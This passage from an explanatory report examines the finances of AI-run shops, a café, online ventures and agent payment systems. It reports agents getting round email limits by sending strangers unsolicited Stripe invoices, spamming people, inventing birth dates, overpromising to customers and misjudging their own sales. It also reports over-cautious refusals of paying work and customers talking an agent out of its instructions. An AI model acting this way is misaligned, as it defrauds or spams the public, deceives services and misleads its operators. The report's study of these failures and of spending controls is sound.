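These are Luna's own descriptions, and they may give it too much credit. The store lead, Felix Johnson, told Bloomberg that he had helped start the programme for showing local artists' work, which Luna's post presents as its own achievement. By September a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", alongside an AI with a checklist, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistook for a loose coaster. He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

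In April Luna wrote that it could "technically" fire people. In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written the relevant policy but had forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned the employee and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

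### The first $13,000

In late April the *New York Times* and Bloomberg reported that the shop had lost about $13,000. Around the same time, the founders told Leib that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth of goods. The difference is also about $13,000, so the reported loss was probably just stock purchases minus sales.

If so, the figure overstates the loss by counting the full cost of unsold candles and books, which are still worth something and may eventually sell. It also understates the loss by leaving out rent, wages, the contractors and the cost of running the model. A shop will nearly always look bad on this measure just after filling its shelves, and will look good while selling off old stock.

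The shop's sales of $2,000 over about 13 days come to roughly $150 a day, and rent alone is $250 a day. At that rate, the shop would have lost money even if its stock had been free.

### What it would take to break even

Luna calculated that the shop would have to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. That comes to about $15,000 over a 30-day month, and the $7,500 rent is about half of it.

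Most of the other half is wages. The opening hours on Andon Market's home page add up to 56 a week. Johnson negotiated his pay up from $21 to $24 an hour, and two other employees earned $22. One person at $22 for every opening hour costs $1,232 a week, or $176 a day. Luna's daily total then looks like this:

*$250 rent + $176 wages + $74 for everything else = $500*

The $74 has to cover electricity, insurance, payroll taxes and the model. It would not be enough to pay a second employee, though visitors in April saw two people working at once. With two on duty, rent and wages alone come to $602 a day.

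"Make $500" could mean $500 in sales or $500 after paying for the goods. Only the second would cover these expenses. Luna told Sherwood News that it was aiming for an average margin of about 35%. If *F* is the daily cost of keeping the shop open and *m* is the margin, the sales it needs are:

*F/m = $500/0.35 ≈ $1,430 a day*

That is more than nine times what the shop was selling in April. Luna was enthusiastic about its tungsten cubes, which cost $162 and sold for $225, but it would have to sell eight a day to earn $500.

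Claudius did not have high fixed costs, because Anthropic provided the space for its fridge and customers served themselves. A week without customers costs Andon Market nearly $3,000 in rent and one person's wages, whereas the office shop lost little more than some stale food. Good purchasing helps much less when fixed costs are this high. Even if Luna had negotiated its margin up from 35% to 45%, the shop would still have needed sales of about $1,110 a day to cover those costs.

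### What was left in September

A reporter for the local news site SFGate visited the shop about five months after it opened. According to the article, which Slashdot quotes, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

The shop was doing worse than the remaining $60,000 suggests. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, one employee for 22 weeks costs about $27,000, and Luna had already spent $15,000 on stock by April, for a total of about $80,000. If sales did not cover the cost of the model and all the bills came out of Luna's account, the account could have had no more than about $20,000 left.

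So someone else was probably paying some of these costs. Johnson told Axios that rent and operations were covered for three years. (Andon Labs is a separate company, not an arm of Anthropic as Axios says.) If Andon paid the rent from other funds, the shop had used up at least $77,500 by September, not counting any wages or compute that Andon also paid for separately.

Luna's forecasts were poor. In April it said the shop could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. A few weeks after the opening, Luna described the shop as "on track".

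### Mona's café

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona managed the finances and supplier contracts, set the menu and hired the first barista, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). Mona's budget was about $21,000, much smaller than Luna's.

Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by mid-May the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of the budget left. The budget had fallen by more than $16,000 in about four weeks. The café had spent about $22,000 if its sales revenue went into the same account, but if the revenue was kept separate, sales had covered about a third of its spending.

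Some of the spending was avoidable. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to Andon's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

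Mona repeatedly over-ordered items such as napkins, reportedly because old orders had dropped out of the text it could read. This is a fault in the record-keeping as much as in the model. The lost records don't explain the eggs, which were a mistake the first time Mona ordered them.

A barista who worked for Mona told the news agency AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Hanna Petersson of Andon's technical staff said in the same report, Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that the company would have stepped in if the salary had been too low. An employee who buys supplies for the café is lending it money, which would not appear in the café's balance until someone repaid him.

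### Booming or losing money?

On 15 May, around the time that Daily Sabah described a café struggling to make a profit, PYMNTS (2026) published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. The headline referred to the first two weeks. AFP counted 50 to 80 customers a day, which is plenty for a new café with a tiny staff, but sales were only about $200 to $300 a day, or roughly the price of a coffee per customer. A café can have that many customers and still lose money, especially in its first month.

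Andon runs several businesses, which is a second source of confusion. Its founder said in June that one was doing so well that it had become boring, but he was referring to the vending machine in Anthropic's office, which had no rent.

| Date in 2026 | Business | Reported result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Shop | $13,000 lost | Probably stock bought minus sales |
| Mid-May | Café | "Business boomed" | The first two weeks of trade |
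| Mid-May | Café | Under $5,000 left of $21,000 | Set-up and running costs together |
| June | Office machine | Doing very well | No sales or profit figures |
| September | Shop | $60,000 left of $100,000 | A balance that probably excludes some bills |
| September | Shop and café | Both losing money | Andon's own statement, without amounts |

The café's fall in cash also overstates its running losses, because a new café has to buy equipment and initial supplies before it opens. If it had kept spending at the same rate, its last $5,000 would have run out in less than two weeks. It was still losing money in September, so either its losses had shrunk considerably or Andon had put in more money.

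The September statement comes from Andon's post about Pion, a platform that lets other people hand businesses over to agents. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) summarises the post in Japanese. Andon blamed high rents and staff costs, said that both businesses improved noticeably with each better model, and expected them to become profitable. Andon gave no figures for the improvement, and it now has a commercial interest in others sharing its optimism because it has Pion to sell.

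### Customers who come to see the AI

Andon Market, a gift shop, had a story on the front page of the *New York Times* within weeks of opening. Its home page advertised this along with coverage by *USA Today*, NBC News and a local television station. Some customers told Axios that they had gone out of their way to visit after hearing about the experiment.

Luna's April post acknowledged that curiosity brings people in once, and that they return only if the shop is good. Curiosity seems to have brought in few buyers. A visitor saw few customers in April, according to iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*. When SFGate's reporter arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon, nobody else was there. When *IEEE Spectrum*'s reporter talked to the clerk about an hour into the clerk's shift, two people had come in. Both had taken free pins and stickers, but neither had bought anything.

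The publicity may be worth much more to Andon than to the shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the start-up, and admitted that writing about the dismissal only helped. A shop that loses several thousand dollars a month could still be cheap advertising for a company whose customers are AI developers. Johnson told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." A second AI-run shop on the same street would get much less attention for the same rent.

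### Is the AI to blame?

Most small shops with random stock, steep prices and a $7,500 rent would struggle under any manager. Nobody gave a human manager the same premises and $100,000, so Andon Market's losses don't show that a person would have done better.

Andon's founders also made the shop harder to run. They chose the street and the rent, and they left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. When SFGate's reporter tried to buy a can of Olipop soda, the clerk was not allowed to sell it to him, and Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. This arrangement is useful for studying how people deal with an AI, but an ordinary shopkeeper would have let the clerk take the money.

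Other problems were Luna's own doing. It chose the stock and set the prices, and the *Times* found the front windows empty in April. The schedule that closed the shop for three days, the toilet seat covers and the forgotten attendance policy suggest that Luna could do single tasks but lost track of things over weeks. Backlund similarly thought that Luna could buy goods, set prices and find staff, but lacked something more strategic. These mistakes are good evidence of Luna's weaknesses because they would be mistakes in a busy shop too. They probably cost the shop much less than the lack of customers did.

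An AI manager also has to pay people for work that a shop owner could do in person, and better judgement won't change that. The owner of a small shop can do the accounts and serve customers. Luna can do the accounts, but it can't open the door, shelve a delivery or stop a shoplifter. Keeping one employee in the shop during opening hours costs about $64,000 a year at $22 an hour, on top of the cost of running Luna.

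## Online businesses started from nothing

An online business avoids the rent and shop wages that Andon Market has to pay. An AI agent can quickly build a website, take card payments through it and sell something that costs little to deliver. But most agents that tried this got a site running and then found almost no customers.

### HustleGPT

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the designer Jackson Greathouse Fall announced on Twitter that he had given the model $100 and told it to make as much money as possible. He called the experiment HustleGPT. GPT-4 had no tools, so it was an adviser rather than an agent. Greathouse Fall promised to buy whatever it recommended and to update it on the balance.

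GPT-4 proposed a website that would recommend environmentally friendly products and earn a commission when readers bought them. It chose the name Green Gadget Guru, wrote text for the site and planned some advertising. Greathouse Fall registered its web address, set up the site and posted updates.

The posts drew millions of views, and some viewers wanted to invest. On the second day Greathouse Fall reported a cash balance of $1,378.84. One investor had paid $500 for 2% of the business, valuing it at $25,000. The growth came from investors rather than commissions. At a 4% commission, a website would have to sell about $32,000 worth of goods to earn the extra $1,279, which is hardly possible for a site two days old.

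HustleGPT's balance had grown nearly fourteenfold, but money from investors is not revenue, so its net profit at that point was probably zero or slightly negative. Many people tried similar prompts that month under the same hashtag, but their attempts were much less novel to investors.

### Charity and T-shirts in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the website AI Digest, gives several agents a computer each and a shared group chat, and lets the public watch. In the project's first 30 days, in spring 2025, the agents ran for about two hours a day and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, both charities, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. With four agents at a time, that comes to roughly $8 per agent-hour, before subtracting the cost of compute.

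Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, setting up the donation page, running a Twitter account and sending out a press release. Other agents had more trouble reaching an audience, and Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot. People in the chat helped and distracted the agents about equally. Sonnet once drafted a thank-you email to donors using a made-up address, and a person had to explain why it would not be delivered.

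The agents tried again in 2026 with much stronger models and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donors had been viewers. The organisers had closed the chat to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents were also under a strict rule about unsolicited outreach to humans, according to a post by one of them, *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026). They ended up promoting the campaign mostly to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

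Between the two fundraisers, the Village held a contest to see whose merchandise store could make the most profit. It ended on 16 July 2025 after about three weeks. The agents designed the goods, and a company called Printful printed and posted each item after a customer had ordered it, so they didn't have to buy stock. An organiser checked their accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025):

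| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini | 4 | $106 | $22 |

All four stores made money by this count, which is rare among cases of this kind. But $255 is very little for three weeks of work by four agents, and the organiser's figures don't list compute costs. The Village also supplied an audience, and at least one viewer bought a shirt that was too small to wear because the store offered only extra-small.

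Opus promoted its store mainly by publishing a great many articles on Telegraph, a free publishing site, while Sonnet relied on discounts, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Gemini must have listed at least one product, because the organiser found four orders in its account, although the AI Digest summary, which an AI wrote, says it never did. The agents also needed a person's details for the verification steps and used an organiser's, according to Gemini's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*.

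The agents misjudged how their own businesses were doing. o3 thought it had no orders when it had eight. Opus mistook its number of active orders for its total. After the contest, Gemini blamed a bug when Printful's "Continue" button stopped working, but Gemini had been trying to price shirts below what Printful charged to make them.

### Two thousand blog posts

The blog-writing agent in Benavides's report got its $200 from the blogging platform, so it didn't have to persuade readers to buy anything. Qu and colleagues mention the agent in a single sentence and don't give its costs.

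Whether the agent made a profit at 10 cents a post depends on how it worked. At the Claude Haiku 4.5 prices from the mug shop example, writing a 1,000-word post in one go uses about 1,400 tokens and costs less than a cent, which leaves about 9 cents. An agent that clicks through the platform's website might take 20 steps and read 30,000 tokens at each, which costs 60 cents a post. It would have lost about $1,000 in the week.

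Even a profitable blog might not stay profitable for long, because a platform that pays for readers' attention has good reason to remove an account that publishes two thousand posts a week, or one every five minutes.

### An app with 61 users

In 2026 Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Saul in charge of an existing product for 24 hours. The company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes how Saul took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs gave Saul its own Mac, an email address, $350 and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

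Saul started by checking the app's cash, revenue and users. It found several possible improvements to the code and made some of them, then decided its time would be better spent finding users. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products. It also ran into login errors when it tried to buy advertisements from Apple and Meta.

Saul got its best result by emailing Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a patient forum for irritable bowel syndrome, and asking to mention the app there. Roberts agreed, but a bot check stopped Saul from posting, so it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he did.

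Saul's other methods were worse. It sent a lot of email to people who had signed up to test the app. It also paid $99.50 for 50 testers from a service called TestFi and set up the campaign to encourage them to buy the app. Any resulting sales would only have returned the business's own money, minus fees. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the price six times, starting with an offer of $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free.

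After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue. The balance had fallen to $250.50, a drop that exactly matches the price of the testers. Even if all five new users came from that campaign, they cost about $20 each. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, so the other $347 or so was presumably spent on compute.

Saul lost another three hours, an eighth of the time it had, when its Mac crashed. The browser had used up all the memory, and Saul never noticed. Even with more time, Saul probably would not have gained access to Reddit.

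### Seven agents with $300 each

Bottleneck Labs then ran a larger test with seven models and no existing product. According to its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each agent had 72 hours, a Mac, a bank account with $300, an email address, and an account with the payment company Stripe. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. They attracted 11 real visitors and no customers. The only payment was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

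Together the agents spent $359.80 of their $2,100 and used about $2,800 worth of compute. Each agent spent an average of about $51 on its business and used $400 of compute. An agent that had to pay for its own model would on average have used up its $300 after about 54 hours, even if it bought nothing else. Most of the agents were paused for most of the test, by their own choice. One running on the model Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

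The lack of sales doesn't say much about the products. Suppose that a product was good enough for 4% of visitors to buy it. The chance that 11 visitors would all leave without buying is still:

*0.96¹¹ ≈ 0.64*

The 2,797 emails are better evidence because there were so many. If each one had even a 1 in 500 chance of producing a sale, the agents should have made five or six sales. But they sent many of the emails to the same people, so they reached far fewer than 2,797 people.

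### From blocked email to invoices

Quinn, the agent running on Qwen 3.8, built a service called CodeProbe that checks software published on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Quinn wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them to the owners. In return for a free audit, one developer posted that he had found his report useful.

Then Quinn reached the outgoing email limit at Inkbox, its email provider. Quinn bought a subscription to Mailjet, a bulk email service, and sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked it too.

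Stripe emails an invoice to the customer when a business finalises it. These emails come from Stripe's own system, so neither block affected them. Quinn decided to "pivot to a delivery mechanism I fully control" and sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered.

Quinn seems to have sent its sales pitch as a bill because bills get delivered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that charging for a deeper audit was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free one. Email providers limit new senders to protect people from unwanted mail, but Quinn treated the limit as a fault in its delivery method.

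Bottleneck Labs found that the Grok agent also sent invoices through Stripe. The agent had started ApplyBoost, a service that rewrites CVs. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and offered the job seekers a free check and a paid rewrite. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. When the agent hit its email limit, it noted that Stripe's invoices "bypass" the limit and sent $81 worth, bringing the total invoiced by both agents to $12,431.

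Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents once it noticed, and voided all the invoices before anyone had paid. Any payment might well have been a mistake, since a busy company can easily pay a small bill without asking who ordered the work. Such a payment would have appeared as revenue in the agent's account, but it would have been closer to fraud than to earning.

The instruction to make as much money as possible, together with a lack of permitted ways to reach people, seems to explain the agents' behavior better than the deadline does. Saul's price cuts came near the end of its day, but Grok's agent began mass emailing early and, according to Bottleneck Labs, skipped marketing altogether. Two different models behaved similarly, so the behavior was probably not specific to one of them.

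### Make Me a Million-Bench

Andon Labs, the company behind the shop and the café, ran a test with stricter rules, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, at the end of November 2026 and published it on 5 December. In the test, AIs come up with their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Andon's Pion platform.

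Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the conditions. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could start further agents to help it. Four rules applied:

- no contacting strangers to sell to them
- easy refunds
- delivery within 24 hours
- nothing that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot

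The first rule excludes most of what the agents in Bottleneck Labs' test did. The last rule is hard for a language model to meet, because chatbots give away much of what it can easily make.

The businesses opened on 30 November, ran for 77 hours and all lost money:

| Model | Loss of each business | Sales | Revenue | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume $18, Shack Atlas $30, Nolan Drawing Office $64, Jolly Take $81, Gathered Portrait $254 | 0 | $0 | $447 |
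| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright $95, Translated by Tomorrow $104, Rescheck Desk $134, Santa Picked Up $177, Same Day Funeral Programs $503 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,013 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew $130, ClearLoad $265, Hearthwish $273, Giltpost $303, DayRun Print $311 | 1 | $128 | $1,282 |

The 15 businesses lost a total of $2,742 and made 12 sales worth $825.91. Faisal gives these totals, and they match the sum of the sales and losses that Andon Labs lists for each business. The loss excludes compute costs, which Andon did not publish. If each business used compute at the same rate as Bottleneck Labs' agents, the 15 would have used about $6,400 worth, more than twice the published loss. The models and prices differ, so the true cost could be well above or below that.

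Andon ranked the models by average profit, and Astra came first because it lost the least, though an agent that did nothing would have ranked higher by losing nothing. Andon commented that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers it could have served. It also asked for human help 21 times, partly because it would not accept websites' terms of service for a business.

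Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Rescheck Desk, which sold reports that builders need for energy-code permits, took in $316 from four sales, and Same Day Funeral Programs took in $338 from two. Neon worked more independently than the others, finishing tasks itself that they passed to a person. But it twice made up a birth date on a sign-up form, and it promised customers things it did not yet have.

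Faisal says the test allowed no human help, which seems to conflict with models passing tasks to a person. Presumably people could help with a few formal steps but not with running the business.

### What a click was worth

All 12 sales came through Google Ads, where a business pays each time someone clicks on its advertisement. Whether this makes money depends on the conversion rate, meaning the share of visitors who buy:

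*highest affordable price per click = conversion rate × (average sale − cost of delivery)*

Fable's average sale was $697.91 ÷ 11, or about $63, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Before the cost of delivery, a click was therefore worth:

*0.017 × $63.45 ≈ $1.08*

Faisal says people who run such businesses typically convert about 4% of clicks into orders. At that rate, the same click would have been worth $2.54. If delivering an order cost $10, the two figures would fall to 91 cents and $2.14.

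Fable must have paid a good deal more than $1.08 per click. It spent about $1,711 in total, the sum of its revenue and its losses. Eleven sales at a conversion rate of 1.7% imply about 650 clicks, so it spent up to $2.64 per click, depending on how much went on things other than advertising. If it had sold as well as people do, converting 4% of those clicks, it would have made about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. It would still have lost about $70, even with no extra delivery costs.

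Revenue per sale also varied widely. The reports for builders brought in $79 each and the funeral programmes $169. The other five sales, four by Santa Picked Up and one by Translated by Tomorrow, brought in about $44 altogether, or less than $9 each. If 1.7% of visitors bought in every case, a click was worth $2.87 to the funeral business and about 15 cents to the two cheapest businesses. Search advertising is hard to buy at 15 cents a click. In practice, the share of visitors who bought will have differed too. The funeral business still lost the most because it spent about $840.

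An agent could improve this sum by charging more, converting more visitors or paying less for each click. A product that people search for urgently helps with the first two, and funeral programmes were a clever choice in that respect.

### Why customers were harder to find than products

In nearly all of these cases, the agents could make something to sell. They wrote websites, designed shirts and built a code-checking service that at least one developer liked. A few years earlier, building these products would have been most of the work. Now anyone with a subscription to a good model can build them, including the agents' potential customers, so a working product no longer gives a new business much of an advantage.

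Getting people's attention is still hard, and websites make it harder for bots. A new human founder can tell friends, post from a ten-year-old account or phone a former colleague. An agent starts with an empty inbox and a new account, as a spammer does. Reddit, Product Hunt and email providers can't easily tell the two apart, and Quinn soon differed little from a spammer. Freelance tests such as the Remote Labor Index don't measure whether an agent can get attention.

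A new business with no reputation can attract visitors by buying Google advertisements, but people are less likely to buy from a business they don't know. Some of the gap between 1.7% and 4% may therefore come from the sites being new and having no reviews, rather than from the agent's salesmanship.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the website of a business run by an agent called Tally. Tally had $100 and 60 days to make $10,000 without spamming or pretending to be human. It was selling a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Reaching $10,000 would take 257 sales, which means about 6,400 visitors at a conversion rate of 4%, or about 15,000 at Fable's 1.7%. By the end of the second day, the site had received 24 visitors, with no sales or sign-ups.

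Most of the cases that brought in money started with an audience. Greathouse Fall had a viral thread, and the Village agents had viewers. Fable's 11 sales are more impressive because its customers were apparently people who were searching for a permit report or a funeral programme and didn't care who had made it.

### What 77 hours can show

Within three days, Fable showed that it could open a business, take a stranger's money and deliver something. That was too little time to tell a bad business from a slow one. Ten of Andon's 15 businesses sold nothing, but a business that would average one sale a week has a 63% chance of selling nothing in 77 hours.

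Luck could also have produced a profit. Rescheck Desk spent about $450 and made four sales at $79. Six sales would have put it slightly ahead. If it averaged four sales every 77 hours, it would make six or more about 21% of the time, and the headline that every business lost money would have been false. The low conversion rate is harder to explain by luck. If Fable's true rate had been 4%, it would have made 11 sales or fewer in only about one in a thousand such tests.

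In a short test, the full setup cost is also set against only three days of sales. There is no time for search engines to list a new site, for customers to come back or for the agent to drop ads that don't work. The December timing may have helped the Santa business and hurt others. Faisal reports Andon's view that models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The best support for that view is Rescheck Desk, which recovered about 70% of its costs, excluding compute.

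A business that pays $2 for a click worth $1.08 loses 92 cents on every visitor, so more time would help only if it used that time to improve its conversion rate, prices or advertising. On its second day, Tally found another AI selling similar kits. The other AI had been in business for about 200 days, and its site still showed $0 in revenue.

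## Wallets, bank accounts and keeping the money

Most of the agents described so far spent money from an account that a person or company had opened and could close, but a few had a wallet. The difference matters most when something goes wrong, because it determines who can stop a payment and whether anyone can get the money back.

### Ways to hold the money

The simplest arrangement is a wallet whose private key the agent's software can use. The developer can prevent payments by shutting the program down or by using another copy of the key to move the coins. Once a payment has gone through, generally only the recipient can return it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether freeze tokens to enforce sanctions, but this does little to help someone who has paid the wrong person.

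A developer can also build limits into the wallet. The money sits in a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs exactly as written. The contract might block any payment above $100, or any that would take the day's total above $500. Allen and colleagues also describe circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permission to spend when money starts leaving unusually fast. A limit in the agent's instructions is much weaker, because it works only while the model follows it, and customers often talked Claudius out of its instructions.

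Another option is to have a person co-sign. The wallet requires two keys for every payment, one used by the agent and one held by the person. This is safer but slow, and a person who approves hundreds of payments a day will probably stop reading them.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of agents that handle money, distinguishes four levels of independence. At the lowest, the agent gives advice and people carry out every transaction. At the second, the agent makes approved kinds of payment within strict limits and people decide the exceptions. This roughly describes the *Wall Street Journal*'s vending machine, with its $80 limit. At the third, people only review the agent's spending from time to time. At the highest, they set its goals and leave the payments to it.

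A developer may want to prove that nobody, including the developer, can take the agent's money. One way is to keep the wallet's key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The agent's program creates the key there and never reveals it, and the hardware issues a certificate identifying the code it is running. Marino and Juels report that developers can already run agents built with Eliza this way on a network called Oasis.

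The protection has gaps. Allen and colleagues point out that outsiders have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and that the certificate is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the code does. The code could, for example, pay its developer every Friday. The machine's operator may also be able to restore an earlier saved state, which erases whatever the agent has recorded since then. The operator can always switch the machine off, and if the machine held the only copy of the key, no one could move the money.

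With ordinary money, a person or company opens the account and gives the agent a card number or a login, as Andon Labs did for its shop. The bank can reverse payments, which helps when the agent makes a mistake, but a customer who pays the agent's business by card can also dispute the charge weeks later. Money in the account is therefore less secure than the same sum in a wallet.

### Payment systems for agents

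Several companies have built payment tools specifically for agents. Coinbase's AgentKit lets a developer give an agent a wallet, with which it can send cryptocurrency and publish smart contracts. Coinbase also started x402, a way to pay for a web page or an online service at the moment of requesting it:

1. The agent requests the page.
2. The website replies with error code 402, "Payment Required", along with payment instructions.
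3. The agent's software makes the payment, usually in a stablecoin.
4. The agent repeats the request and receives the page.

The agent doesn't need an account with the website. Code 402 was part of the web's original design, but paying a few cents per page never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute this to the effort of deciding whether each page is worth the price. An agent can decide quickly, using a rule its owner sets once.

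Card fees are too high for small payments. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives a typical minimum of 30 cents plus a percentage. The 30 cents alone would be 30 times the price of a one-cent page and 17% of the price of a $1.80 job, the average on Virtuals.

The Machine Payments Protocol, developed by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, also uses code 402. It lets an agent set aside a sum and draw on it while using a service. Mao and colleagues judged it the most mature of these systems in early 2026. They found x402 in early use, while AP2, which Google announced, had no widely adopted implementation. The number of payments would be a poor measure of real demand for any of them, because a developer testing an agent makes the same kind of payment as a customer.

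Visa and Mastercard instead let agents buy things for consumers through the existing card networks, so the customer's bank can still decline a purchase or handle a dispute.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a payment | Who can take the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet with a key the software can use | Whoever runs the software or has a copy of the key | Only the recipient, by returning it |
| Wallet with limits or a co-signer | The same people, the wallet's program or the co-signer | Only the recipient |
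| Key sealed in protected hardware | Whoever runs the machine, by switching it off | Only the recipient |
| x402 with a stablecoin | Whoever controls the wallet, or the stablecoin's issuer | Only the recipient, though the issuer can freeze the tokens |
| Bank account or card, including the card networks' schemes | The account holder, the bank or the card company | Often the bank or card company |

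### Who owns the money

An agent is not a legal person, so it can't own money, be a party to a contract or owe tax. Those rights and duties belong to the person or company behind it, even if the wallet's key is held in a machine they can't open. That person or company also bears the blame for what the agent does. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

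An agent has no identity documents to show a bank, so its account is in somebody else's name. Cryptocurrency involves fewer identity checks. In the United States, 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, treats businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. The checks are therefore concentrated where cryptocurrency is turned into ordinary money. An agent that earns stablecoins may be able to spend them on servers without converting them, but it would have to convert them to pay a landlord in dollars.

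Websites also ask for identity details. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Astra refused to accept terms of service, Neon invented birth dates, and another model refused to enter a false one. Astra's caution has some basis, because terms of service are a contract that can bind only the business or its owner. But an owner can authorise an agent in advance to click "accept", much as an employer lets an assistant order supplies. Authorisation doesn't solve the birth date problem, because an agent has no birth date and has to ask for a real person's. Inventing one gives the website a good reason to close the account, perhaps with money still in it.

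### A trust for Truth Terminal

In October 2024, Andy Ayrey wrote that he planned to set up a legal entity, a "trust or similar", for Truth Terminal's wallet of gifts, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them.

The bitcoin from Marc Andreessen may have had stronger protection. *Truth Terminal: AI Bot Wins $50K Bitcoin from Marc Andreessen*, apparently a repost of a TechCrunch article from December 2024, describes a dedicated wallet that required approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council" for any withdrawal. That would be a form of co-signing in which people approve withdrawals and the bot has no vote. The two descriptions may refer to different wallets, or Ayrey may have added the council later.

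By early 2025 Ayrey had decided to set up a foundation, CryptoRank reports. Truth Terminal then held more than 500 kinds of memecoin, worth $43 million on paper, but selling them would have ruined many of the projects behind them. According to Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*, Ayrey sold the bot's Fartcoin privately, on condition that the buyer held the tokens "responsibly". The two sides in a private sale agree on a price, so the sale doesn't push the market down the way selling into a small trading pool can.

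A trust or foundation would protect the money if Ayrey went bankrupt, and would oblige whoever ran it to follow its stated purpose. But the bot would still own nothing. More generally, Xu points out that an agent behind a shell company or a trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is considering a legal form designed for agents. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" that an agent would manage day to day. The company could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its single member, a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded, and would be liable for its debts only after failing to do so or after using it for fraud or a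 wilful violation of the law.

These companies would exist only within a supervised 30-month trial, which excludes banking. A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which ones to admit. Each company would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with that it is a test. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

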